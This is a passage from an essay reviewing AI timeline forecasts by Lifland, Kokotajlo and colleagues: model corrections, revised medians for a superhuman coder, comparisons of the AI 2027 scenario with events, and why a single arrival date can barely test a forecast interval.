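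The fix and other corrections, many suggested by a reader named Peter Johnson, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. Its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. An update in May 2025 had already moved Lifland's median in the gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that Lifland had made another mistake, in his reasoning about cost and speed, and that better calculations would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data. Both are longer than his median of 6.9 months but well inside his wide interval of 1 to 48 months. Still, titotal argued that the models severely understated the uncertainty, and the reply concedes this to some extent.

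### One gap instead of seven

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both models. It drops RE-Bench and the separate gaps, and extrapolates METR's time horizons to the level at which AI could replace a company's coding staff. Users can add a single gap for whatever the horizons miss. It also models in more detail how AI, computing power and human researchers combine to produce progress.

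The newer model gave a median of 2032 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the earlier models. Most of the change came from modelling AI's help with research less optimistically, which moved the group's views more than the new evidence from 2025 did. Uncertainty about a model's structure can therefore matter as much as the uncertainty expressed by its intervals.

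The new model has fewer stages, but its result still isn't robust. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model, compared with eight in its own. It notes that changing *d* alone could move the new model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Lifland still adjusted the output by hand, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model. He gave a P10 of mid-2027 and a P90 of 2085. Measured from the start of 2026, his P10, median and P90 are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. A lognormal through the P10 and median, like the lognormals he had used for the gaps, would have put the P90 at 28 years, or 2054, so his final forecast had a much longer late tail.

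### Events against the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions of a scenario they had written themselves with events, and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. If those rates held, the scenario's milestones would have overrun ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3. The estimate depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the February comparison, grouping them by category gave 58–66%, but the median over individual predictions was 84%.

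Meanwhile, the forecasts moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December and April. Based on new measurements, he concluded that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. He made that second change on judgement, because one new model had impressed him.

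Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon automated coding would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they therefore added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their dates became only slightly earlier, and they felt somewhat more confident.

Three months later they moved their forecasts considerably earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to match a company's best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish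 of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

This is consistent with the 75%, which averages many predictions since early 2025, while the new figure concerns how much AI is speeding up research now. But not everyone accepts the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a great deal.

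The revisions also show how hard it is to allow for unknown errors. Lifland's model originally forecast 2028, but he moved his own forecast to 2030, and in December 2025 he was glad he had. By November 2026 he expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, so by his own estimate the adjustment now looks like a mistake.

### What a single outcome can test

A superhuman coder can arrive at most once, so Lifland's 80% interval can be checked against only one outcome. An arrival in 2027 would probably fall inside the interval, but it would also fall inside a much wider one or one that deserved only 50% confidence. So far, only the early end has been tested. December 2025, the P10 of his gaps model, passed without a superhuman coder, an outcome that had a 90% probability under the model. The late end can't be tested until after 2050 unless a superhuman coder arrives first.

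Even the error in the code would be hard to detect from the outcome. The original version of the simpler model gave a 55% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave about 30%. Someone who hadn't seen the code and considered the two equally credible would end up 65% confident that the original was the better forecast if the coder arrived by then, and 61% confident in the corrected version if it didn't. People found the error by checking the model against the past and reading the code, which gave a much clearer answer than waiting would have.

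With a correlation of 0.7, dating all seven gaps would give only about as much information about a forecaster's general bias as dating 1.3 independent ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also note that the benchmarks needed to date these milestones don't exist yet. The forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. If one happened, even the single outcome would be lost, and the effort would be a censored case however long it took afterwards.
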